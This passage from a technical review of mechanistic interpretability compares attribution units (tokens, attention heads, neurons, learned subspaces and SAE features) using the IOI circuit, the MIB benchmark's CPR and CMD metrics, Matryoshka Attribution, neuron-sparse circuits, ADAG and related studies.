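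They then learned a mask over these directions, much as others have done for whole components. Lowering a direction's mask value weakened that direction in the attention-score matrices. In the other matrices, lowering the mask value replaced the direction's input with the value from a corrupted prompt.

On IOI, the mask kept about 9% of the directions. The reduced model gave the same top prediction as the full model on 77% of prompts, and its accuracy was 70%, against 79% for the full model. The learned masks preserved the model's probabilities much better than masks that kept random directions or those with the largest $\sigma_k$.

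That 9% is less compact than it seems. Based on the ranks of the matrices, it is roughly 3,200 of 37,000 directions, only slightly fewer than the total of about 3,350 in the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. However, the mask also covers the MLP blocks, which the circuit study left intact. Ahmad and colleagues found sparse masks in those blocks too, but did not identify what individual MLP directions do.

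They did propose roles for directions inside three Name Movers, based on how each direction affects attention:

| Head | Direction | Pattern on IOI prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 1 | Strongly favours the first token of any text |
| 9.6 | 7 | Favours names (+3.52 on average) over actions such as "gave" (−4.44) |
| 9.6 | 28 | Favours names, often more at their first mention |
| 9.9 | 16 | Scores repeated names 2.31 lower than their first mentions |
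| 10.0 | 20 | Favours the indirect object on 54% to 59% of prompts |

Direction 16 of head 9.9 fits the circuit well, since the S-Inhibition heads steer this head away from the repeated name. *Talking Heads* (2024) studied this connection and found that heads communicate along particular singular directions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) similarly found that a few singular vectors often carry the signals between IOI heads. The result for head 10.0 is much weaker, because guessing between two names would favour the indirect object on 50% of prompts.

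Ahmad and colleagues inferred these roles from attention scores and didn't test them by changing one direction at a time. Their interventions used a different task, completing sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". They replaced the values along gender-related directions with the average values for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". At twice the strength, the rates were 100% and 67%. These directions can influence the pronoun, but reversing nearly all predictions for both pronouns required at least five times the normal strength.

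One direction in head 11.7 resembles the heads in layer 0. It has a large $\sigma_k$ and writes towards "her" and "she", but its average activation was almost the same on "he" prompts (0.755) and "she" prompts (0.774), so it couldn't help the model choose between the pronouns, and the mask removed it. Even within a single head, a strong contribution to the output can be unrelated to the choice the researcher wants to explain.

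### Different questions and real conflicts

All three levels support the same basic account of IOI. The repeated name matters because it changes where later heads attend, and the signals that cause this change occupy only part of what those heads write. The account needs all three levels. The token score for the second "John" doesn't show the suppression, the paths show which heads are involved, and patches inside the heads distinguish the position signal from the name signal.

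The methods disagree about layer 0 because they measure different things. Its heads contribute a great deal to the calculation, but most of that contribution is the same when no name repeats. The second "John" gets opposite signs for a similar reason. Credit divides up the result of one run, while replacement compares that run with one on a sentence in which no name repeats.

The token methods, by contrast, disagree with each other. For the same model, prompts and logit difference, the second "John" receives 2.1% of the positive credit from AttnLRP, 7.3% from UNPACK and 26.2% from CP-LRP. These differences come from the rules for dividing credit, and replacing the token can't show which division is right because it measures a different quantity. The location of the name signal is also unresolved, since two heads fit it equally well and learned subspaces fit it better than either. One possible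 test is to patch the learned subspace in one head at a time and measure how much of the combined effect each head produces.

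## How do units of different size score on shared benchmarks?

Most studies of attribution methods use their own prompts, models and replacement values, so their scores are hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues, standardizes all three. One track tests how well a method finds the attention heads, MLP blocks and connections a model uses to perform a task. The other tests how well it finds a known variable inside a single internal vector. Researchers can submit results to a public leaderboard, which scores them on hidden prompts.

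### Tasks, models and counterfactual prompts

Both tracks use four tasks:

- IOI, with new names, places and objects.
- Arithmetic, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?", with numbers of up to two digits.
- Colour questions, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered options. The prompt contains the answer, so the model only has to pick the matching letter.
- ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions at grade-school level, with an easy and a hard part.

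The feature track adds RAVEL, a collection of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not all of them appear under every task. GPT-2 small, for example, appears only under IOI because it answers just 6% of the colour questions correctly.

Every prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts. For IOI, the component track replaces the second "John" with a third name. For the colour questions, a counterfactual can move the correct answer to another position, change the option letters, or both. Fixing these pairs matters because the scores depend on which counterfactual is used.

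### CPR and CMD

To score a ranking of connections, MIB keeps the top share $k$ of them and gives the rest their values from the counterfactual prompt. It then measures the logit difference $m$ and calculates the faithfulness of the circuit $C_k$:

$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $N$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the intact model. MIB repeats this at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% and summarises the curve in two ways:

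$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that favour the right answer, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) increases with any departure from the intact model, so 0 is best. MIB keeps the units with the highest scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD, so that the CMD circuit can also include components that oppose the answer.

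Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and −1 with everything replaced. Method A's top half of the connections gives a logit difference of 4, so $f = 5/5 = 1$. Method B leaves out connections that oppose the answer, and its top half gives 6, so $f = 7/5 = 1.4$. With only three sizes and the trapezoidal rule that MIB uses, the results are:

| Method | $f$ at 0%, 50% and 100% | CPR | CMD |
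|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0, 1.4, 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

B has the better CPR because its circuit outperforms the model on the task, while A has the better CMD because its circuit behaves like the model. A circuit built from a random ranking typically recovers none of the model's performance until it includes more than half of the connections. The recovered fraction then rises from 0 to 1 over the last half, which gives a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75.

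### Connections and whole components

Mueller and colleagues compared rankings of connections with rankings of nodes, where a node is an attention head, an MLP block or the input. Most of the methods were versions of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. The table gives CMD scores for Llama-3.1 8B, and lower scores are better.

| Ranking | IOI | Arithmetic | Colours | ARC easy | ARC hard |
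|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Connections, with integrated gradients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Nodes, attribution patching | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Nodes, with integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Information flow routes | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

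Connections beat nodes on every task. Information flow routes, which use no counterfactual prompt, did worse than random on IOI.

Replacing each connection in turn and measuring the exact effect was not reliably the best method. On IOI, it had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where integrated gradients scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they ran this slow method on fewer examples and because replacing one connection at a time misses interactions between connections.

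They also trained a small Transformer to follow a known IOI circuit, so they could check rankings against that circuit. They measured how often a connection in the circuit ranked above one outside it. The better version of integrated gradients on connections scored 0.81, and integrated gradients on nodes scored 0.62. Exact replacement scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. But the known circuit is defined as a list of connections, so this test also favours methods that score connections.

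### What a node costs

MIB has to express the size of every circuit in the same currency, and it chose connections. Keeping a node costs as much as keeping all its outgoing connections. If a circuit keeps only some dimensions of the node's output vector, it pays that fraction of the price:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} \frac{\text{dimensions of } u \text{ in the circuit}}{\text{all dimensions of } u}$$

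The sum runs over the connections from a node $u$ to a later node $v$. If we count the query, key and value inputs of each head separately, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so the smallest circuit, which is limited to 0.1% of them, can hold 32. Name Mover head 9.9 has 76 outgoing connections, so the whole head doesn't fit. A method that ranks individual connections could keep only the head's link to the logits, which counts as one connection.

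Mueller and colleagues got around this by running the node methods on single dimensions of each node's output. A "node-level" unit in their tables is therefore smaller than a head, but it can't distinguish between the places where the head's output goes. The comparison is more about whether a method can choose among those destinations than about unit size.

Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor node results to this way of measuring size. It must explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. On ARC, the node circuits scored close to random, which means they did badly even when they kept a large part of the network. The same measure of size also applies to CPR, where nodes sometimes scored higher than connections. With integrated gradients on the colour questions, nodes had a CPR of 1.87 and connections 1.05 in Llama-3.1, compared with 1.71 and 1.64 in Gemma-2. Scoring the same circuits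 under several definitions of size would show how much the definition matters, but Mueller and colleagues report only one.

### Finding a variable inside a vector

In the feature track, a method gets a causal model with a named variable and has to find the features of an internal vector that encode that variable. A feature can be a single dimension of the vector, a direction or an SAE feature. Except on IOI, the score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that produce the answer the causal model predicts.

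For multiple-choice questions, the causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the right option is fourth in the original prompt, with the letters A to D, and third in the counterfactual, with the letters E, Z, F and L. Patching the position should change the answer from D to C, the third letter in the original prompt, while patching the letter should change it to F. Because these answers differ, a method has to separate the two variables to do well on both.

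For addition, the variable records whether the ones digits produce a carry. The sum 17 + 25 produces a carry and 30 + 47 does not, so patching the variable from the second sum into the first should change the first sum's answer from 42 to 32.

The table shows how often the patched Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answer, in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Features | Answer position, colours | Answer position, ARC easy | City's continent | Carry |
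|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace from DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected plain dimensions | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 62 (74) | 37 (56) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace to behave like the variable, had the highest average for every variable except the carry in Gemma-2. SAE features averaged lower than plain dimensions in every comparison.

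DAS has an advantage because the causal model supervises its training, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without information about the variable being tested. The comparison between SAE features and plain dimensions is fairer because both use the same supervised procedure, a learned mask, to select from a fixed set. It shows that these publicly available SAEs did not isolate the chosen variables any better than plain dimensions did. It doesn't test whether SAEs are useful for finding variables that nobody has thought of, which DAS can't find.

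The carry results are weak for every method. In Gemma-2 they are at chance, with DAS at 31%. Gemma-2 splits numbers into single digits, whereas Llama-3.1 treats a two-digit number as one token, and Mueller and colleagues think this explains why the two models' results differ. The models may not use a carry at all, or they may store it in a form that no set of directions captures. So a poor score can mean that the causal model is wrong rather than that the method failed.

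### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for a competition. Three teams entered the component track and one entered the feature track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

One team averaged the scores of three versions of attribution patching with those of a learned mask. On the private IOI prompts, this raised CPR from 1.89 to 2.43 in GPT-2 small and from 1.73 to 1.88 in Qwen-2.5, compared with integrated gradients alone. (The baselines here are the private-set results of Mueller and colleagues, because those in the competition's table match the public set.)

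Another team noticed that a connection's score can be positive on some prompts and negative on others. They resampled the training data, discarded connections whose sign was unstable, and reserved a fixed share of the circuit for connections with positive scores. In Llama-3.1, CPR on IOI improved from 2.04 to 2.39, but CMD on the colour questions worsened from 0.14 to 0.45.

The third team's method scored whole paths from the input to the logits. Its CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, not far below the random score of 0.72. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly best. They did not compare running times.

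The feature-track team added a nonlinear step to the training of DAS. In Llama-3.1, average accuracy on RAVEL rose from 75% to 84% for the continent, from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language. Accuracy for the carry did not improve (53% compared with 54%). A more powerful version with an extra neural network did about as well. Arad and colleagues caution that these gains need further checks because a nonlinear search has so much freedom.

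### Matryoshka Attribution

A learned mask normally finds a circuit of one size, and a researcher who wants another size has to train again. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead learn one ranking that should work at every size. Each unit has a score $s_i$, which starts at zero. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a random budget $k$, the number of units to keep.
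2. Find the constant $c_k$ for which the weights $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$ add up to $k$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but set each unit to $\alpha_i$ times its normal value plus $1 - \alpha_i$ times its value on the counterfactual prompt.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to increase the logit difference.

Suppose three units have scores of 2, 0 and −2. Their weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 with a budget of 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 with a budget of 2. Every weight grows with the budget and the order never changes, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

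After one step of plain gradient descent, the method's expected scores are approximately proportional to a version of integrated gradients that weights each point $t$ on the path by $6t(1-t)$, minus the average over all units. Further training lets the scores reflect how units act together. The final scores only rank the units, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. They are therefore not complete, and the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to them.

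In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that the connection-level version led the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. It was ahead on every combination of task and model, by 46% to 343%.

The method also did well on nodes. On the validation prompts, its average CPR was 2.06, compared with 1.30 for integrated gradients with ten steps and 1.15 for replacing one node at a time. It needed 500 training steps, whereas replacing one node at a time took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes per task.

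### What a CPR above 1 means

A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over all sizes, the circuits favour the right answer more than five times as strongly as the intact model does. The training maximises the logit difference, so the circuits leave out whatever opposes the answer. This helps find components that support an answer, but the circuits model the network's behaviour poorly. Because $|1 - f|$ is never smaller than $f - 1$, CMD is at least CPR minus 1. The same circuits would therefore have an average CMD of at least about 4.6, far worse than random.

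Another experiment by Arora and colleagues supports this reading. On ten node-level tasks, they trained the ranking to reproduce the intact model's output probabilities instead of maximising the logit difference. Average CPR fell from 1.67 to 0.98, close to the 1 that a perfect copy would score. The new rankings were just as good at finding small circuits that preserved the answer.

Arora and colleagues themselves identify two flaws in CPR. It has no upper limit, so a huge value at one size can hide failures at others. It also measures area on a linear scale of size, so circuits with up to 10% of the units account for only a tenth of the score, even though small circuits are usually what researchers want. They therefore propose a second metric, compactness:

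$$\text{Compactness} = \frac{1}{\log k_n - \log k_1} \sum_i (\log k_{i+1} - \log k_i)\, \frac{A(k_i) + A(k_{i+1})}{2}$$

Here $A(k)$ is the share of prompts on which a circuit of size $k$ still ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one. Compactness lies between 0 and 1, and every tenfold increase in size has the same weight. If $A$ is 0 at 0.1% of the units, 0.5 at 1%, and 1 at both 10% and 100%, compactness is (0.25 + 0.75 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

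When circuits are scored on compactness, Matryoshka Attribution loses its lead. For connections, it averaged 0.83 on the validation prompts, compared with 0.93 for integrated gradients. A version that draws small budgets more often reached 0.92 and kept a CPR of 6.29. However, compactness, like accuracy, does not measure how strongly the circuit favors the right answer.

### Heads, neurons and SAE features

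Arora and colleagues also applied the method to different units in Llama-3.1 8B. The table shows their average results on the eight tasks shared by all the units, four on subject-verb agreement and four on arithmetic. "Matryoshka" is the standard version, and IG stands for integrated gradients.

| Units | Separate score at each token | CPR, Matryoshka | CPR, IG | Compactness, Matryoshka | Compactness, IG |
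|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | No | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| MLP neurons | Yes | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| MLP neurons and heads | Yes | 6.3 | 1.3 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SAE features of MLP outputs | Yes | 5.8 | 1.2 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Finer units allow a much higher CPR, but only when the method trains for it. With integrated gradients, the differences are small. Finer units probably help because a ranking can then discard the part of an MLP block that opposes the answer and keep the rest, while a ranking of whole blocks has to keep or discard the whole block. Compactness changes little between heads and neurons.

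SAE features again did no better than neurons. But with ten times as much training, the gap in CPR almost closed (6.9 for SAE features and 7.0 for neurons), so some of the original difference came from how quickly the method learns.

A high CPR also doesn't guarantee that a method has found the neurons that matter. Earlier experiments identified neurons in layer 18 that help Llama calculate the answers to the four arithmetic tasks. A conventional learned mask had a CPR of 3.6 on addition, well above the 1.0 of integrated gradients, yet it recovered these neurons no better than chance. Matryoshka Attribution ranked them very highly, but only after Arora and colleagues tuned a setting of its training algorithm. With the default setting, it also did no better than chance.

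The methods also score known heads differently. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, Matryoshka Attribution and AttnLRP gave a high score to head 9.6, one of the three Name Movers, while integrated gradients and single replacement ranked it among the lowest.

### Which comparisons are fair

The safest use of these results is to compare methods on the same units, because the prompts, replacement values and number of units are then the same and only the ranking differs. A method that trains on the logit difference still has an advantage on CPR, so a comparison should also include CMD or compactness.

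Comparing units of different sizes is much less reliable. Arora and colleagues measure a circuit's size as a percentage of all units of its kind, so 0.1% can be one unit or thousands. Llama-3.1 8B has 1,057 nodes, so 0.1% is a single head or block. It has about 1.6 million connections, so 0.1% is about 1,600. It has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, and scoring each neuron separately at each token gives about 4.6 million units for a ten-token prompt, so 0.1% is about 4,600. One head can rarely do a task alone, so coarse units are at a disadvantage however well the method ranked them. MIB's common measure of size avoids this problem but is biased towards connections.

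The experiments also differ in which parts of the model they leave intact. When the units are neurons or SAE features, the experiment replaces only MLP activity, and the attention heads keep running without counting towards the circuit's size. These units also have separate scores at each token, so a circuit can keep a neuron at one word and replace it at another. The rise in CPR from 1.4 to 6.2 coincides with all these changes, so we can't attribute it to finer units alone. Neurons and SAE features are the closest match in the table, since both divide up MLP activity and have separate scores at each token, although their totals differ.

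Scores from MIB's two tracks can't be compared with each other either. One track evaluates methods for finding which parts of the whole network support an answer, and the other tests whether features at a chosen place carry a chosen variable. An accuracy of 77% for DAS and a CMD of 0.01 for connections therefore have no common scale. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is artificial, since better features could lead to better circuits. However, DAS subspaces don't directly provide the units of a circuit.

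Neither track scores the prompt's tokens on their own. The component track treats all the embeddings as a single input node, and the token-by-token units used by Arora and colleagues are neurons, heads or features at a position, not the words themselves. The existing IOI prompts would make a token track trivial because the original and the counterfactual differ only in the second "John". Any method based on replacement would therefore attribute the whole effect to that token. A useful test would need counterfactuals that change several words, only some of which affect the answer.

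## What is gained and lost by choosing a finer unit?

Tokens divide the input, components divide the architecture, and subspaces divide the content of an internal vector, so the three don't fall on a single scale from coarse to fine. In the IOI task, for example, an S-Inhibition head writes the position signal at the final "to". We have to name a token position, a head and a direction in the head's output to describe that event fully.

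Each division can be coarse or fine. We can score a document by paragraph or by word, a network by layer or by neuron, and a vector by large subspace or by single direction. The table gives the number of units in Llama-3.1-8B for the 14-token IOI prompt, excluding the start marker that Llama adds.

| Unit | Number | Number with a separate score at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | 14 | – |
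| Attention and MLP blocks | 64 | 896 |
| Attention heads | 1,024 | 14,336 |
| MLP neurons | 458,752 | 6,422,528 |
| SAE features, with 32,768 in each layer | 1,048,576 | 14,680,064 |
| Possible directions | unlimited | unlimited |

The SAE row is based on one dictionary per layer, each with 32,768 features, which is eight times the 4,096 dimensions of the model's vectors. Training a larger dictionary gives more features from the same model.

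In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) survey a network's internal units, which they call mediators because they carry the input's effect to the output. They compare mediators by how many there are, how hard they are to search, whether they are built into the model or learned afterwards, and whether people can interpret them. Whole layers are few and easy to test, but each mixes many functions. Heads and neurons are built in and finite in number, but usually polysemantic. Learned directions can be easier to interpret, but there are infinitely many candidates, and finding good ones takes training data, computation and often a hypothesis.

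### The cost of searching

Replacing units one at a time is slower in larger models, because they have more units and each run takes more compute. Testing every neuron at every token of the IOI prompt would take 6.4 million runs. Testing pairs would take far more, since there are about 105 billion pairs of neurons even without separate scores for each token.

Gradient methods avoid most of the computation needed to test single units. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) compared gradient estimates with the effects of actually removing active SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model at the time, and found a correlation of 0.8 in its case studies. A large number of units is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid neurons or features, although gradients still miss many of the interactions that make pairs worth testing.

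Much of the work of using learned directions is training the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on one layer. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million active. In that SAE, they found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model could list them all. They estimate that isolating a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with roughly a billion active features. However, several broader features can together identify a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

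### Native and learned units

Native units have no reconstruction error. They also remain available after further training, while a learned dictionary may need retraining if someone fine-tunes or edits the model.

Another option is to train a model whose native units are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues set most of a model's weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After they removed everything unnecessary for a task, the remaining neurons often corresponded to natural concepts and had simple connections between them. However, making the weights sparser made the models less capable. The researchers add in a post that such models are extremely expensive to train and that the method will probably never be suitable for training frontier models directly.

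A small, readable circuit can also be wrong. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicates the main results and gives four lines of evidence that the pruning step produces unfaithful circuits. It warns that optimising circuits only for small size and good performance can produce misleading explanations.

### Reading tokens, neurons and features

Tokens are the easiest units to recognise, but they can be hard to interpret. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example "Socrates is human; all humans are mortal; therefore Socrates is mortal." A high attribution score for "Socrates" could reflect the particular name, its role in the argument or its capital letter. Polysemantic neurons are also ambiguous, whereas an image patch that shows a dog's ear has fewer possible meanings, all closely related.

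Templeton and colleagues tested whether SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons. They first checked whether the features merely duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They then inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand, and found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts and were significantly harder to interpret than the features.

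An automated test on 100 features and 100 neurons gave the same result. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly better for features. This is good evidence that a typical feature in this SAE was easier to describe than a typical neuron, but it doesn't show that the descriptions were complete. Templeton and colleagues could check that the described concept was present when a feature was strongly active, but had difficulty measuring how reliably the feature responded when the concept appeared.

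A random sample also gives equal weight to features that matter very little. Zhang and Wang grouped the features in more than 600 SAEs by their average share of the total activation. They asked a language model to use a description of each feature to rank three texts by how strongly they activated it. The model got the exact order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest shares and 64.1% for the rest, where chance is 17%. The difference is small, but the lower score is for the features that account for most of the activation.

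The dominant features also had more near-duplicates. In one SAE for a small Pythia model, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They rarely fired together but wrote in similar directions, and adding either direction raised the logit of the same test word by a similar amount. An attribution would credit one feature or the other for nearly the same effect, depending on the wording of the prompt.

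### Sparse circuits made of neurons

If each concept is spread over many neurons, we might expect a circuit of neurons to be much larger than a circuit of SAE features. Mueller and colleagues' survey cites an earlier comparison in which removing SAE features was significantly more effective than removing neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built on the code from that comparison and found that two changes closed the gap between neurons and SAE features.

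The first was to use the neurons' activations. Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in the MLP block's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, but no such step acts on the output numbers. Arora and colleagues think the circuits are smaller because this step encourages the model to align useful information with individual neurons.

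The second change replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a form of relevance propagation. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten in this study.

The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are". Some prompts had a distracting noun between the two, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Arora and colleagues ranked units on 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence types and tested each ranking on 40 new pairs, replacing removed units with their averages. They counted the same neuron at two different tokens as two units. Keeping only about 200 units preserved nearly all of the logit difference, and removing those units eliminated nearly all of it. A five-token prompt has about 2.3 million such units, so 200 is less than 0.01% of them.

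Circuits of SAE features of the MLP outputs had to be about as large as circuits of neurons. The neurons also did well when the ranking method used no counterfactual prompts, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the conclusion. As in the benchmark tests of neurons, the circuit sizes don't count the attention heads, which were left intact.

### How far the findings conflict

Templeton and colleagues asked whether a random neuron has one clear meaning across general text, whereas Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons a model needs for one narrow task. A neuron that responds to plural nouns, chemical formulas and French surnames would be hard to label, but it could still be one of the 200 that matter for verb agreement.

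The studies conflict on whether researchers need learned features to find small circuits. Learned features were not necessary for verb agreement, at least with these SAEs, although the difficulty of reading neurons had encouraged researchers to assume they would be. SAE features also did no better than neurons at preserving a model's answers, which matches the benchmark comparisons. The studies used different models, so neurons in Llama may also be easier to read than those in Claude 3 Sonnet.

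Arora and colleagues' main example shows how much work remains after finding a sparse circuit. They asked an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 important neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top prediction in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For instance, when they weakened the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

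Individual neurons can have clear effects. Across 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. But the readable diagram contains only 9% of the neurons in this circuit, and Arora and colleagues chose those neurons partly because they were readable. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

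### ADAG: grouping and describing neurons

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers, automates the manual steps. It takes the important neurons for a set of prompts and gives each one two profiles. The input profile measures how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile measures how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. ADAG groups neurons with similar profiles, and language models then write and score a description of each group.

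The input profile is needed because the word at which a neuron fires may not explain why it fired. The researchers sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found the texts that activated them most strongly. The eight preceding tokens explained most of the activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, activation depended increasingly on earlier text. Early-layer neurons can also affect distant outputs. In more than half of the cases tested, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

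To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the similarity $a$ of their input profiles and the similarity $c$ of their output profiles. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.6, their combined similarity is 0.72. If two neurons respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the output, their combined similarity is 0. This matters because changing a group that contained both neurons could produce effects that cancel. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with about 10% for a standard clustering method.

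ADAG scores a description by giving it to another language model, which predicts the profile from the description alone. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, the predictions had these average correlations with the real profiles:

| Profile | Descriptions by a human expert | Descriptions by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Output | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison favours the language model, because ADAG generated 20 descriptions for each group and kept the one with the best score. Also, the scores measure how useful a description is to another language model, which may differ from how useful it is to a person.

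Changing the groups tests them more directly. For the Dallas question, the model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off most other groups one at a time had little effect.

ADAG also found neurons that influence whether the model gives harmful medical advice. Switching off a group of 13 raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, but it also raised the rate of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Another group was labelled "urgent medication reminders", but the researchers concluded from its effects that it probably handled instructions in general, so a plausible label can still be misleading.

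### ELIA: explaining the results to non-specialists

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) tests whether people without interpretability training can understand analyses of a language model's components. ELIA is a web application with three pages. One shows token scores as a heatmap, one compares a prompt's internal vector with those of known tasks, and one draws a circuit of learned features. ELIA analyzes the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, and a larger model that can also read images explains each chart in ordinary language.

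ELIA then splits each explanation into separate claims and checks them against the data behind the chart. It confirmed 87% to 92% of the claims about token scores and 96% to 98% of those about circuits. It checks numbers directly, but the model that writes the explanations helps judge its own more general claims. The checks test only whether the text matches the analysis, not whether the analysis is faithful to OLMo-2.

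Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models, used ELIA for about an hour. They answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA reduced the barriers to understanding. The high scores fit that conclusion, but the study had no comparison group without the explanations, and the questions may have been easy. With only 18 participants, a correlation would need to be about 0.47 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for experienced users. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for context.

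The token heatmap was the hardest display to use, even though its units were ordinary words. Participants preferred displays they could explore, such as a three-dimensional map of tasks and a tool for examining small parts of a circuit. The full circuit graph often overwhelmed them. People's understanding therefore depends on how many units they see at once and how those units are displayed, as well as on the kind of unit.

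### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Everyone who studies a given model has the same neurons, but two people who train SAEs on it can get different features. One reason is dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

Features can also vary between dictionaries of the same size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to the feature was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled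 off at about 8%.

This matters for attribution because the scores depend on the dictionary. Suppose a model's internal vector is (2, 1) and the logit is the sum of its two numbers, which is 3. One dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations of 2 and 1. Another has (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), with activations of 1 and 2. Both reconstruct the vector exactly with two active features:

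| Dictionary | Score of first feature | Score of second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

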